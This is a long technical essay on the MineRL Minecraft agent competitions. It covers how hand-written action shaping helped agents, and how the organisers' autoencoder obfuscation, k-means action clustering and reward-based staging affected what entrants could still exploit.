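An experiment with the fifth-placed entry of 2019 gives a direct measurement in Minecraft. Kanervisto and colleagues had trained the agent to imitate human players, who very rarely craft anything. The basic crafting command is "none" in 99.93% of the recorded frames, and the command for crafting near a table is "none" in 99.96%. The agent reliably gathered wood and made a crafting table, but it seldom placed the table, even when it needed one to make the next item.

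The team then used a script to supply the crafting actions for three trained agents, and their scores rose by 30%, 37% and 92%. All three increases were statistically significant, and the most improved agent sometimes got as far as making an iron ingot.

The three agents came from the same training code, so the script's value depended heavily on what each network happened to learn. It also depended on the rest of the agent's behaviour, because a script can only craft from materials the agent has gathered. These agents were fairly weak, and the same script might add much more to one that reliably found iron.

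### The two tracks of 2021

The 2021 MineRL competition had an obfuscated track and another track with most of the restrictions removed. In the unrestricted track, entrants saw readable labels, could write any behaviour by hand, and could train for as long as they liked on any hardware. According to Kanervisto and colleagues' report on the competition, three teams scored in both that track and the final round of the obfuscated track.

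| Team | Unrestricted track | Obfuscated track, final round |
|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 22.97 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 76.97 |
| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 8.84 |

WinOrGoHome's best entry in the unrestricted track found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes, and those diamonds account for about 215 of its 645.55 points. Nobody found a diamond in the obfuscated track, which X3 won with 76.97 points. Since the same teams appear in both tracks, differences in skill between teams can't explain the gap.

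Other differences between the tracks can explain the gap in scores. WinOrGoHome trained on about 2.5 billion frames, or roughly four years of continuous play, while the obfuscated track allowed 8 million, or 111 hours. The team also designed more elaborate rewards to lead the agent from one item to the next, which the obfuscated track prohibited. For that track, the organisers also retrained every entry on one graphics processor in an altered version of the game. The scores are noisy too. WinOrGoHome's best submission scored 645.55, while its final model averaged just over 560.

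WinOrGoHome's agent learned all its behaviour from reward, using 20 hand-designed actions with masks. It also had 300 times more practice, so we can't tell how much the actions helped. X3's unrestricted entry, which made an iron pickaxe in 70% of episodes and found a diamond in 10%, is easier to interpret. The team scripted every stage except chopping trees, so extra training could only have improved that stage, and hand-written behaviour probably explains most of X3's gap between the tracks. To isolate the effect of obfuscation, someone would have to train one algorithm for the same number of frames with and without readable labels.

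The NetHack Challenge had a similar outcome. NetHack is a dungeon-exploration game with randomly generated levels, and the contest admitted both trained agents and symbolic bots, which follow hand-written rules. Kanervisto and colleagues note that the symbolic bots won by a considerable margin. That contest also took place in 2021, so it doesn't show how current learning agents would compare. But it supports the organisers' worry that, without restrictions, a leaderboard may mostly rank entrants by how well they understand the game.

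### Playing with a human's controls

Another way to limit action shaping is to give the agent the same controls as a human player. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, did this in Minecraft. Their agent sees only the screen, acts through a keyboard and mouse twenty times a second, and has to craft items through the game's menus. They chose these controls so that the agent could learn from ordinary recordings of human play and nobody had to design a special interface.

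This makes learning from reward much harder. Collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even when the agent already faces a tree. A policy that presses the attack key half the time at random succeeds with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 10^{-18}.$$

Baker and colleagues therefore began with imitation. They trained a network on 1,962 hours of labelled play to infer which keys a player had pressed, using the frames before and after. They used it to label the actions in about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, and then trained a policy to predict those actions. At this stage, the agent made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the hired human players. After further training from reward, it could craft diamond tools, which no computer agent had done before.

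Later versions of MineRL adopted the same approach. Most of their environments return only an image of 360 by 640 pixels, without the inventory counts. The agent has 23 on-off controls and a camera control. The on-off controls alone allow about 8.4 million combinations, nearly five times as many as before.

Human controls make designers' shortcuts harder to write but don't rule them out. A rule that crafts a pickaxe when the agent holds enough planks now has to get the number of planks from the screen. A programmer could still write a macro that opens the menu and moves the cursor by fixed distances. Designers can also still discretise the actions. The 2025 agent Dreamer 4 uses the standard keyboard and mouse, but its designers reduced mouse movement to 11 values on each axis, which gives 121 combinations.

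### Diamonds since the competitions

The agents that have found diamonds differ in what they see, how they act and how much experience they had.

| Agent | Observations | Actions | Experience | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome (2021) | Recent images and item counts | 20 chosen actions, with masks | About 35,000 hours of practice | 21 in 100 episodes |
| VPT (2022) | Image | Keyboard and mouse | Human play, then 194,000 hours of practice | Found diamonds and crafted diamond tools |
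| Dreamer 3 (2023, first version) | Image and inventory | 25 chosen actions | 1,400 hours of practice | At least one for 24 of 40 trained agents |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Image | Keyboard and mouse | 2,500 hours of human play, no practice | In 0.7% of 1,000 episodes |

The Dreamer 3 algorithm learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described it in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (*Nature*, 2025). They used the same settings for Minecraft as for more than 150 other tasks, so the algorithm itself contains no special knowledge of the game.

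The environment, however, did contain such knowledge. The first version of the paper, by Hafner and colleagues in 2023, lists the changes:

- The 25 actions were specific to the diamond task and couldn't make most of Minecraft's 379 craftable recipes. Crafting took one step.
- The agent could look only 60 degrees up or down.
- Blocks broke 100 times faster than usual.
- The jump key stayed down for 200 milliseconds after each press, because a single step was too short to trigger a jump.
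- The observations included the highest count of each item so far in the episode, to show the agent which milestones it had reached.

Even with this help, diamonds were rare in that first version. Only 24 of 40 trained agents found one, and the most successful agent found diamonds in just six episodes. In the later version, every trained agent found at least one. Dreamer 3 is therefore strong evidence that a general algorithm can learn a long chain of tasks from reward, but it did so in a simpler game than the one people play.

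Dreamer 4 removed most of these simplifications. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes how the agent learned from recordings alone. It first learned to predict how the game responds to each action, then practised inside its own predictions. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%.

During the test, the agent still followed a list of 25 instructions that the designers had written by hand: mine 10 logs, craft 20 planks, craft a crafting table, place it, and so on up to the diamond. The list contains much the same knowledge as a crafting script, although the agent had to learn how to carry out each instruction with the mouse and keyboard.

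A comparison in the same work indicates how much this guidance helps. The researchers trained versions of the agent with and without task instructions, before any practice inside the model. With instructions, the agent made a stone pickaxe in 89.4% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 16.9%. Without them, the figures were 38.4% and 0.1%. During training, the instructions also gave the network information about what the human player was about to achieve, so the written order of steps may account for only part of the difference.

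## Obfuscating actions and observations with a learned embedding

A crafting script works only if the programmer knows which command crafts a pickaxe. The simplest way to hide this is to consistently replace each label with a meaningless one, without changing the game itself. Organisers of General Game Playing competitions did this before MineRL existed. The MineRL organisers went further and replaced the labels with vectors of 64 numbers computed by a neural network.

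### Renaming the words in a game's rules

In General Game Playing, a branch of AI research, a program receives the rules of an arbitrary game and has to play it without human help. The rules are written in a logical notation called the Game Description Language (GDL). The program receives them only when the game starts, according to Stanford's course notes, *Game Description*. The field took its modern form at Stanford University in 2005, according to *Procedural Content Generation for GDL Descriptions of Simplified Boardgames* (2015).

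Strass (2026), in *Game Description Language*, describes tic-tac-toe with rules like these:

```
legal(P, mark(I, J))  :-  true(cell(I, J, b)) & true(control(P))
next(cell(I, J, P))   :-  does(P, mark(I, J)) & true(cell(I, J, b))
next(control(o))      :-  true(control(x))
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and capital letters are variables. The first rule lets player P mark the cell in row I and column J if the cell is blank (b) and it is P's turn. The second puts P's mark in that cell, and the third passes the turn from x to o.

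A programmer who expected tic-tac-toe could write a player that searches the rules for "cell" and "mark" and then loads a prepared strategy. To prevent this, game managers commonly replaced the words with nonsense:

```
legal(P, wug(I, J))   :-  true(dax(I, J, fep)) & true(blick(P))
next(dax(I, J, P))    :-  does(P, wug(I, J)) & true(dax(I, J, fep))
next(blick(tove))     :-  true(blick(zorp))
```

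The words "legal", "next", "does" and "true" stay unchanged because every player needs them to read any set of rules. Stanford's notes list ten such reserved words, along with the whole numbers from 0 to 100, which GDL uses for scores. A renaming program that keeps all reserved symbols therefore also keeps the 1, 2 and 3 that number the rows and columns.

The nonsense version contains everything a player needs, because GDL has no built-in arithmetic, boards or card decks, and a word gets its meaning entirely from the rules in which it appears. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, likewise treat two descriptions with different symbols as the same game if the dependencies between the symbols match. They replace the original symbols with numbered placeholders such as "term1", unrelated dictionary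 words such as "chair", or random strings of five to eight characters.

A program can still analyse the form of the rules. Strass suggests looking for facts that stay true once they become true, such as a mark on a tic-tac-toe board. That search works equally well when the names are nonsense, and it is the kind of general skill the competitions were meant to encourage. But a programmer could get around the renaming by writing code that checks whether a set of rules matches tic-tac-toe under any choice of names and, if so, loads the prepared strategy.

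### Why relabelling leaves the best score unchanged

A reinforcement-learning agent usually gets no rules and has to learn from observations and rewards. Renaming the actions and observations is still harmless in one sense, because it doesn't change how well the best possible policy can do.

Take an environment with states $S$, actions $A$, transition probabilities $P$ and rewards $R$. Let $\varphi$ give every state a new name and $\psi$ give every action a new name, with no name used twice. The renamed environment works in the same way under the new names:

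$$P'(\varphi(s') \mid \varphi(s), \psi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R'(\varphi(s), \psi(a)) = R(s, a).$$

The proof compares policies in pairs.

1. Take any policy $\pi$ for the original environment and give it a partner $\pi'$. If $\pi$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with a certain probability, $\pi'$ chooses $\psi(a)$ in $\varphi(s)$ with the same probability. Since both renamings are reversible, every policy for the renamed environment is the partner of exactly one original policy.
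2. Start $\pi$ in state $s$ and $\pi'$ in $\varphi(s)$. They choose matching actions with equal probability, receive equal rewards, and reach matching next states with equal probability.
3. The same is true at every later step. Each possible episode therefore has a renamed twin with the same probability and the same rewards, so the two policies have the same expected total reward, with or without discounting.
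4. If some policy in the renamed environment beat the best original policy, its partner would beat it too, which is impossible. The same argument works in the other direction.

The optimal values are therefore equal for every state:

$$V'_*(\varphi(s)) = V_*(s).$$

MineRL renames what the agent observes but does not change the game's hidden state. The same proof applies, except that each policy acts on its observation history and the corresponding policy acts on the renamed history.

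The obfuscation must give different observations different vectors. If holding no logs and holding three logs produced the same vector, the agent might be unable to tell whether it could make planks, and its best score could fall. Several obfuscated actions can, however, stand for the same original action. Having ten that all craft a torch doesn't change what the agent is able to do, as long as every original action is still available, but it does change what an agent does when it picks actions at random.

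### Why relabelling affects neural networks

The proof covers the best possible score but not how quickly an agent can learn to reach it, which depends on how the agent uses the labels.

The simplest form of Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the learner updates a single entry:

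$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The labels only index the table, and the formula does not depend on how similar two labels are. If the table starts at zero and the learner breaks ties at random, renaming the labels moves the entries but does not affect learning.

Minecraft has far too many possible observations for a lookup table. A neural network instead computes its output from the numbers in the observation, using the same weights for every input. Similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, so what the network learns about having three logs also affects its response to having four. Relabelling can give unrelated situations similar numbers and related situations very different ones.

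This can matter a lot. For example, suppose a learner has to predict a value equal to the number of logs held, and someone shuffles the labels of the four possible counts.

| Logs held | Value to predict | Shuffled label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

A straight line predicts every value exactly from the original counts. With the shuffled labels, the best-fitting line predicts 1.5 whatever the label. A more flexible model can memorise all four values, but it can't sensibly predict the value for a label missing from its training data. If the case of two logs is left out, a line fitted to the original counts still gives the correct value of 2, while a parabola through the other three shuffled points gives −8.

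Some relabellings do no such harm. If the organisers swap the positions of the log count and the plank count, an ordinary fully connected network that starts from random weights learns just as well on average, because it initially treats all positions alike. Relabelling does harm when it changes which inputs lie close together. The reversible transforms in the 2011 tile-coding experiment likewise kept all the information but hindered learners with a fixed grid.

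### The MineRL autoencoder

In 2019 the MineRL organisers changed some labels for the final evaluation, but the new labels still had readable meanings. The rules also let entrants set some actions by hand, as long as those settings didn't depend on the game's state. In their report on the 2020 contest, Guss and colleagues say that 2019 participants used small, hand-shaped sub-policies that depended on what the actions and observations meant.

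Plain renaming would have been a weak defence in Minecraft. An entrant who received the item counts in an unknown order could chop down a tree, see one number rise from 0 to 1, and conclude that this number is the log count. A few hours of play would reveal most of the list. The 2020 embedding mixes the item counts together, so one more log can change many of the 64 numbers.

The organisers produced the embedding with autoencoders, which are pairs of neural networks trained together. The encoder $g$ turns an original item $y$ into a vector, and the decoder $f$ turns the vector back into the original. Researchers typically use autoencoders to compress data, but here the vector disguises the item. According to the organisers' contest proposal, by Guss and colleagues, one autoencoder handled the actions and another handled all observations except the image.

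The encoder and decoder have different uses during play:

- At each step, the observation encoder turns the agent's inventory and the item in its hand into a vector, which the agent receives with the image.
- The agent answers with a vector of its own, and the action decoder turns it into keys, camera movement and crafting commands.
- In the recordings of human play, the encoders have already converted both the observations and the players' actions, so an agent that imitates the recordings learns to produce vectors in the same code.

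Training has to make the code reversible and also make every vector usable. Let $X$ be the set of original actions or observations, and let $Z = [-1,1]^{64}$ be the set of vectors whose 64 numbers all lie between −1 and 1. This set is a box with 64 dimensions. Guss and colleagues trained the networks, whose weights are $\theta$, to minimise

$$L_X(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_X}\big[d_X(f_\theta(g_\theta(y)), y) + \text{Hinge}(g_\theta(y), Z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{Unif}(Z)}\big[\text{Hinge}(f_\theta(z), X)\big].$$

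The first expectation averages over original items drawn from a distribution $P_X$, which is often uniform. The second averages over points drawn uniformly from the box.

The reconstruction term, $d_X(f_\theta(g_\theta(y)), y)$, measures how far the decoded result is from the original. It is the squared difference for continuous quantities, such as camera angles, and the cross-entropy for discrete choices. The cross-entropy is zero only if the decoder gives the right option a probability of 1. If two different actions had the same code, the decoder would get at least one of them wrong, so a reconstruction error of zero requires distinct codes. Zero error also ensures that the agent can take any original action by sending its code.

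The hinge term for the encoder keeps the codes inside the box. It is zero for a vector inside and grows in proportion to the distance by which each number exceeds the limit:

$$\text{Hinge}(z, [-1,1]^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0, |z_i| - 1).$$

This gives entrants a known range for their observations and keeps every action code within the range the agent may choose from.

The decoder's hinge term decodes random points in the box and penalises the decoder when the result lies outside $X$. Without this term, the decoder would have to be correct only at the exact codes of real actions, which an untrained agent picking random points in a continuous box would almost never hit. Its commands could then decode to invalid actions, such as a camera angle outside the permitted range. With the term, any vector the agent sends from the box should decode to a valid action.

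Guss and colleagues describe this guarantee as approximate. One difficulty is that a key is either pressed or not, whereas the decoder is continuous and the box is a single connected region. The decoder's output must therefore pass through intermediate values along any path from a code with "jump" to a code without it. Usually, the decoder solves this by producing a probability for each option, and the game takes the most probable one. The intermediate values then become a boundary between two valid actions.

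The organisers trained both embeddings to an error of at most $10^{-12}$. As an average over all actions, this would leave practically no room for mistakes. The discrete controls have about 1.7 million combinations. If the decoder preferred the wrong option for just one of them, that combination alone would add at least

$$\frac{\ln 2}{1.7 \times 10^6} \approx 4 \times 10^{-7}$$

to a uniform average, or about 400,000 times the stated error.

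### Why the box needs 64 dimensions

Guss and colleagues require the box to have at least as many dimensions as the original space, so that a lossless code is certain to exist. To see why, suppose the encoder had to turn the camera's two angles into a single number. As the camera moves continuously around a small circle, the code also changes continuously and must return to its starting value. If it rises along the way, it must later fall, so it passes through the values in between at least twice. Two different camera positions therefore have the same code, and the decoder can't recover both.

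This argument doesn't apply to purely discrete choices. Any finite number of key combinations would fit on a line, although the decoder would have to separate millions of closely packed points. If every option of every discrete control gets its own number, the eight on-off controls take 16 numbers and the five item commands take 31. The camera adds two, for 49 in total, so 64 dimensions are enough for the actions.

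More dimensions also make learning harder, because the agent has to choose more numbers at each step. The organisers picked 64 dimensions to be large enough for both actions and observations but small enough for standard algorithms to converge within the competition's computing budget.

### The loss for three actions

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for a game with three actions: turn left, stay still and turn right. The numbers −1, 0 and 1 represent these actions. Any number from −1 to 1 is valid, and the game rounds the decoder's output to the nearest action. The box now has two dimensions, so $z = (z_1, z_2)$.

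Suppose that partway through training the decoder is $f(z) = z_1 + z_2$ and the encoder has produced the codes below.

| Action | Original | Code | Decoded | Squared error | Distance outside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | −1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay still | 0 | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Turn right | 1 | (1.2, −0.2) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

If each action is equally likely, the reconstruction term averages $0.04/3 \approx 0.013$ and the encoder's hinge term averages $0.2/3 \approx 0.067$.

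The decoder's hinge term requires an average over the whole box. For random points, the sum $s = z_1 + z_2$ lies between −2 and 2 with density $(2-|s|)/4$, and the output is invalid when $|s|$ is greater than 1. The average excess is

$$2\int_1^2 (s-1)\,\frac{2-s}{4}\,ds = \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.083.$$

The total loss is about 0.163. More than half of it comes from the decoder's hinge term, because a quarter of the box decodes to an invalid turn.

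Training would change the networks to remove all three errors. One solution has the codes (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the decoder $f(z) = (z_1 + z_2)/2$. The decoder recovers each action exactly, and all three codes are in the box. The average of two numbers between −1 and 1 is between −1 and 1, so every point in the box decodes to a valid output and the loss is zero.

### How much of the box each action gets

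Guss and colleagues call their embedding "volume-preserving". A sensible reading is that each action should get a share of the 64-dimensional box equal to its probability under $P_X$. An agent that picked random points in the box would then behave like one that picked random actions in the original game. The usual mathematical definition, a map that sends every region to one of the same volume, doesn't fit here because a set of key combinations has no volume and a two-dimensional set of camera angles has none in 64 dimensions.

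No term in the printed loss would produce this result. In the three-action game, all four decoders below have zero loss with suitable codes, but they divide the box very differently.

| Decoder | Turn left | Stay still | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(z_1+z_2)/2$ | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| $z_1$ | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| $1.5\,z_1$, cut off at −1 and 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| $z_1^9$ | 3.7% | 92.6% | 3.7% |

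The full embedding leaves even more room for such differences. The reconstruction term constrains the decoder only at the codes of original actions. For each combination of keys and commands, these codes form at most a two-dimensional surface, because only the two camera angles vary continuously. Together, these surfaces have zero volume in 64 dimensions, so almost everywhere in the box only the decoder's hinge term applies, and any valid action satisfies it. The shares therefore depend on the design of the networks, their random starting weights and the course of training.

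A further term could control the shares. If $v(a)$ is the share of the box that decodes to action $a$, the organisers could have added

$$\sum_a \big(v(a) - P_X(a)\big)^2.$$

For the four decoders in the table, this term equals about 0.26, 0.04, 0 and 0.53, so training would favour the equal division. With 1.7 million combinations, measuring the share for each control separately would be more practical. The organisers may have balanced the shares in some other way, but Guss and colleagues report no figures for them.

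The shares matter most at the start of training, when an agent acts more or less at random. Suppose it stands beside a crafting table for 100 steps with the materials for a wooden pickaxe. In the original game, the command for crafting near a table has eight settings, so a random agent picks the right one with probability 1/8 at each step and is almost certain to make the pickaxe. If the right setting occupies 1% of the box, its chance of making the pickaxe in 100 steps falls to 63%. If the setting occupies 0.01%, the chance falls to about 1%.

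An uneven division can also help. Chopping a log takes 60 attacks in a row, and an agent that attacks at random half the time almost never manages that. If attacking occupies 95% of the box, the probability of 60 attacks in a row rises to about 5%. Two embeddings with the same loss can therefore make a task much easier or harder to explore, so a different embedding in the final round could change an entry's score for reasons unrelated to the quality of its algorithm.

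The arrangement of the actions also affects imitation. Suppose human players go around a tree to the left half the time and to the right the other half. A network trained to minimise squared error in predicting their action vectors outputs the average. With the codes (−1, −1) and (1, 1), the average is (0, 0), which means "stay still", so the agent stops in front of the tree. In the original game, a designer could avoid this by having the network choose from a list of named actions. The obfuscated game has no such list, so entrants had to build one from the recordings.

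### The exempt image

The obfuscation did not change the agent's 64 by 64 colour image. Guss and colleagues list this as a limitation of the contest but defend the choice because it encourages research on algorithms that learn from pixels.

There are also practical reasons to leave the image unobfuscated. It contains $64 \times 64 \times 3 = 12{,}288$ numbers, so under the organisers' rule about dimensions its code would need to be at least 192 times as long as the one they used. The code would also scatter neighbouring pixels. Most networks for images are convolutional: they apply the same small filter to every patch and rely on neighbouring pixels being related. Such a network would lose most of its advantage on a scrambled image, and so would the networks pretrained on photographs, which the rules allowed.

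The visible image weakens the rest of the obfuscation. An entrant can send the same action vector for several steps, and if the view swings to the left, the vector decodes to a left turn. Crafting actions are harder to identify this way, but the organisers didn't obfuscate the rewards. The first wooden pickaxe in an episode always brings 8 points, so an entrant can look up the recorded action that came just before those points.

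Entrants could also have undone the obfuscation by comparing the competition environments with the ordinary MineRL environments they were based on. The encoding is reversible by design, so a network trained on matching pairs of plain and obfuscated data could learn to translate between them. The rules prohibited any attempt to bypass the obfuscation, and the organisers reviewed the finalists' code by hand.

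### A new embedding for Round 2

As a technical safeguard against such translations, the organisers changed the embedding for Round 2, when they retrained the entries. Training an autoencoder again from different random weights generally gives a different code, because many codes give equally low loss. In the three-action game, reversing the sign of every code and of the decoder also gives a loss of zero, but (1, 1) then means "turn left" instead of "turn right". A script that sends a fixed vector to craft a pickaxe would probably do something else under the new embedding.

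As with the new textures, the organisers changed the recordings to match the game, so that agents trained by imitation would learn the new encoding.

An embedding would also make it easier to train each submission in a second game, as Guss and colleagues suggested, because both games could use action and observation vectors of the same length. Within Minecraft, the new embedding blocked scripts with hard-coded vectors, but a submission could still work out the useful vectors from the recordings each time the organisers trained it.

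## What entrants still exploited in the obfuscated MineRL competitions

Without readable labels, no team in the 2020 competition could delete the sneak key or write a rule about planks. In that sense, Guss and colleagues are right to conclude in their report that the obfuscation "completely prevented teams from action shaping and feature engineering". But they add that many teams then adopted the same automatic method for simplifying the actions, and the teams' own accounts describe other structure that the embedding left intact. Some of what teams did with this structure would work in any game with suitable recordings, but the rest depended on knowing how people play Minecraft.

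### Clustering the recorded actions

An agent in the obfuscated game has to output 64 continuous numbers at every step, and teams that tried to learn this directly did badly. The team HelloWorld, which described its 2020 entry in *SEIHAI* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), tried a standard algorithm for continuous actions and found its performance unsatisfactory. The team NoActionWasted tried training a network on the raw vectors, without success. Both switched to k-means clustering, which replaces the continuous action space with a short list of typical actions.

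The organisers themselves published a tutorial on the method, MineRL's *K-means exploration*, which uses recordings of people chopping trees. It works as follows:

1. Load the recordings and keep 100,000 of the players' action vectors, each a row of 64 numbers.
2. Choose the number of clusters, $K$, and place that many centres among the vectors. The tutorial uses 32.
3. Assign every vector to its nearest centre.
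4. Move each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the assignments stop changing.
6. Give the agent the centres as its list of actions. If it picks number 17, the program sends the 17th centre to the game.

Steps 3 and 4 reduce the total squared distance between the vectors $x_i$ and their nearest centres $c_k$:

$$J = \sum_i \min_k \lVert x_i - c_k \rVert^2.$$

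The tutorial's agent doesn't learn anything. It picks a random k-means centre every four steps, which explores more sensibly than picking random points in the box because the centres resemble actions people often take. All four learning baselines that the organisers supplied in 2020 used k-means, and so did at least four of the top nine teams.

The team michal_opanowicz grouped actions into 120 clusters, and NoActionWasted used 150. Both trained a network to predict which cluster the player's next action belonged to. The network gives each cluster its own probability, so it doesn't average going left around a tree with going right. NoActionWasted's network also predicted how many steps to repeat each action for, instead of using a fixed number.

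Entrants could still use k-means in Round 2, despite the new embedding, because their submitted code clustered the re-encoded recordings again. K-means discretises camera movement, flattens the key combinations into one list and drops the combinations that people seldom use, all of which entrants had done by hand in 2019. It does this without anyone knowing what the actions mean, and the same code would run on recordings from another game, so it counts as a general method by the organisers' standard.

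### How a crafting action disappears

K-means doesn't distinguish essential rare actions from useless ones. In the readable recordings, the command for crafting near a table was active in about 0.04% of frames. A sample of 100,000 frames would contain about 40 such commands, or roughly six for each of the seven items crafted this way.

Suppose that the six vectors for "craft a wooden pickaxe" lie at a distance of 3 from the centre of a cluster of 20,000 walking frames, and that one centre is still available. Giving separate centres to two groups of $n$ and $m$ vectors, whose averages are $d$ apart, reduces $J$ by

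$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,d^2.$$

A separate centre for the pickaxe would reduce $J$ by

$$\frac{20{,}000 \times 6}{20{,}006} \times 3^2 \approx 54.$$

The spare centre could instead divide the walking frames into two halves, say those with a slight turn to the left and those with a slight turn to the right. If the averages of the halves are only 0.2 apart, this reduces $J$ by

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 10{,}000}{20{,}000} \times 0.2^2 = 200.$$

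Splitting the walking frames reduces the clustering error nearly four times as much as giving the pickaxe vectors their own cluster, so the pickaxe vectors stay in a walking cluster. They move the centre of the original cluster by only about 0.0009, so the game will almost certainly decode that centre as walking when the agent sends it. The agent then can't make a pickaxe, and its highest possible score falls from 1,571 to 11 because every item after the crafting table requires one. Clustering may therefore lower the highest possible score even though the embedding preserved it.

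A larger $K$ helps rare actions get their own cluster centres, because splitting the clusters of common actions reduces the clustering error less and less as those clusters shrink. NoActionWasted found that with fewer clusters, some rare but important actions had no centre. The team BeepBoop chose a large $K$ for the same reason. However, a larger $K$ also gives the agent more actions to explore.

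Ordinary camera movements can disappear too. In *Obfuscated actions + KMeans analysis*, a forum post on his team's analysis, karolisram (2021) notes that agents sometimes "don't have a single action to look up". Entrants could have spotted and filled this gap in a list of readable action labels, but in the obfuscated game they had to infer it from the agent's behaviour, so the obfuscation also made legitimate debugging harder.

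### Jumps in the inventory vector

The embedding gives different inventories different vectors, so an entrant can tell that the inventory has changed, though not which item. Walking usually leaves the vector unchanged, whereas crafting an item changes it immediately, so an entrant can find the crafting actions in the recordings without any labels.

HelloWorld did this in 2020. For chopping trees and digging stone, Mao and colleagues separated the recorded actions that changed the inventory from those that didn't, then grouped each set into 30 clusters. For crafting, they kept only the actions that changed the inventory. If 1,000 of the 100,000 frames in the example change the inventory, the six pickaxe commands make up 0.6% of that set instead of 0.006% of the whole, and none of the set's cluster centres are taken up by the 20,000 frames of walking.

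According to Kanervisto and colleagues, the 2021 team WinOrGoHome gave a frame more weight in training if the vector changed a lot, so that the network would learn more from the key moments.

MajiManji, another 2020 team, found important actions by looking for ones that players took only a few times overall but in most episodes. Mao and colleagues note that only 211 of the recordings came from the diamond task itself. An action that players took once in nearly every one of these recordings would appear about 200 times among all those frames. MajiManji collected such actions in a "necessary action space", and its agent tried one at random from time to time.

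These techniques don't require knowing what the vectors mean, and they could work in any game where a few rare actions change what the player holds. But a team that knows Minecraft has a much better reason to look for such actions.

### Rewards that reveal the stage

The organisers didn't disguise the rewards, and an agent's running total shows almost exactly how far it has progressed. A total of 19 means that it has just made a wooden pickaxe, and 35 means that it has mined stone. The total is ambiguous only where two items carry the same reward. At 7, for example, the agent has made either sticks or a crafting table, and at 67 either a furnace or a stone pickaxe.

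Several teams used the reward to track the agent's progress through the task. Rabbits divided the task into ten stages by reward and trained a separate network for each. MajiManji also turned the total reward into a stage label, and WinOrGoHome added the current reward to its network's input.

The rules prohibited a hand-written switch that depended on the inventory, but a switch that depends on the reward total has nearly the same effect. In the 2020 thread *Division of datasets based on reward*, an entrant, michael-tanaka, asked whether teams could divide the recordings by reward and train a sub-agent on each part. Brandon Houghton, one of the organisers, replied that an agent could learn the relationship between rewards and human actions, but that hand-written reward thresholds sounded like a hard-coded controller. He suggested training a controller whose only input was the reward. The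 entrant then asked whether an if-then rule could at least divide the recordings, and got no answer in the thread.

The organisers were more explicit in 2021. In the forum thread *Can i select dataset in any ways?*, they allowed teams in the restricted track to select recordings by reward, but discouraged them from hard-coding specific reward values and recommended computing the values from the recordings instead. In Minecraft, a program that finds the number 35 in the data behaves the same as one with 35 hard-coded. The difference would matter if the organisers changed the reward table or moved the code to another game.

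Splitting a task into stages by its rewards is a general method, but it only helps if someone has already assigned rewards to intermediate steps. In ObtainDiamond, the organisers did this using their knowledge of Minecraft. If they had rewarded only the diamond, the method would have found a single stage in the recordings.

### The picture and the old recordings

The agent's view of the game remained an ordinary image, so entrants could use anything they knew about images. According to the README of MichalOp's *MineRL2020*, Michal_opanowicz flipped the training images and swapped their colour channels. This makes the training images more varied, and a network trained on swapped colours can't rely on tree trunks always being brown. The technique is common in work on images and isn't specific to Minecraft.

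X3, which won the restricted track in 2021, combined the picture with the clustered actions. *JueWu-MC* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry, which trained a network to find the part of the image that each action affects. The network picked out the object in front of the agent for attacking, and the regions that change most as the view moves for turning. It did not need the name of any action. The method relies on different actions affecting different parts of the view, which is true of first-person games in general.

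The 2019 recordings would have been a much more direct source of information because their labels were readable. In a September 2020 forum post, *Can we use demonstrations given last year?*, an entrant complained that the new recordings were hard to understand. The entrant wanted to use the old ones to locate actions and divide the data, and pointed out that the final agent would still play the obfuscated game. AIcrowd's forum index lists no replies. The official rules appear to exclude this use of the old recordings, since they limited teams to the provided dataset and banned any attempt to bypass the obfuscation. No team description in Guss and colleagues' report mentions using the old recordings.

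Recovering the labels themselves would have been the plainest form of domain knowledge. The new embedding in Round 2 would have made any stored translation useless, but a team could still have used what it had learned from the translation, such as how many clusters an agent needs before every crafting command has its own centre. The team could then submit code that contained that number and nothing else from the translation.

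### Two agents built in stages

Entrants could also still use their knowledge that a player needs wood before stone and stone before iron. HelloWorld and X3 both divided the task along these lines and trained a separate policy for each stage. The percentages below, from Lin and colleagues, are each stage's success rate in episodes where the agent had completed the previous stage.

| Stage | HelloWorld's SEIHAI (2020) | X3's JueWu-MC (2021) |
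|---|---|---|
| Chop trees | Imitation with practice, 60 clusters: 64% | Imitation with practice, 64 clusters: 92% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | Imitation from the inventory vector alone: 78.6% | Vote among ten imitation policies, 5 clusters: 96% |
| Dig stone | Imitation, 60 clusters: 78.3% | Imitation, 10 clusters: 96% |
| Make a stone pickaxe and furnace | Random choice among crafting actions: 84.7% | Random choice among 3 clusters: 87% |
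| Find iron ore | Digging policy mixed with random actions: 23% | Learning from reward: 46% |
| Make an iron pickaxe | Random actions: 0% | Random choice among 3 clusters: 11% |
| Find a diamond | Random actions: 0% | Learning from reward: 0% |

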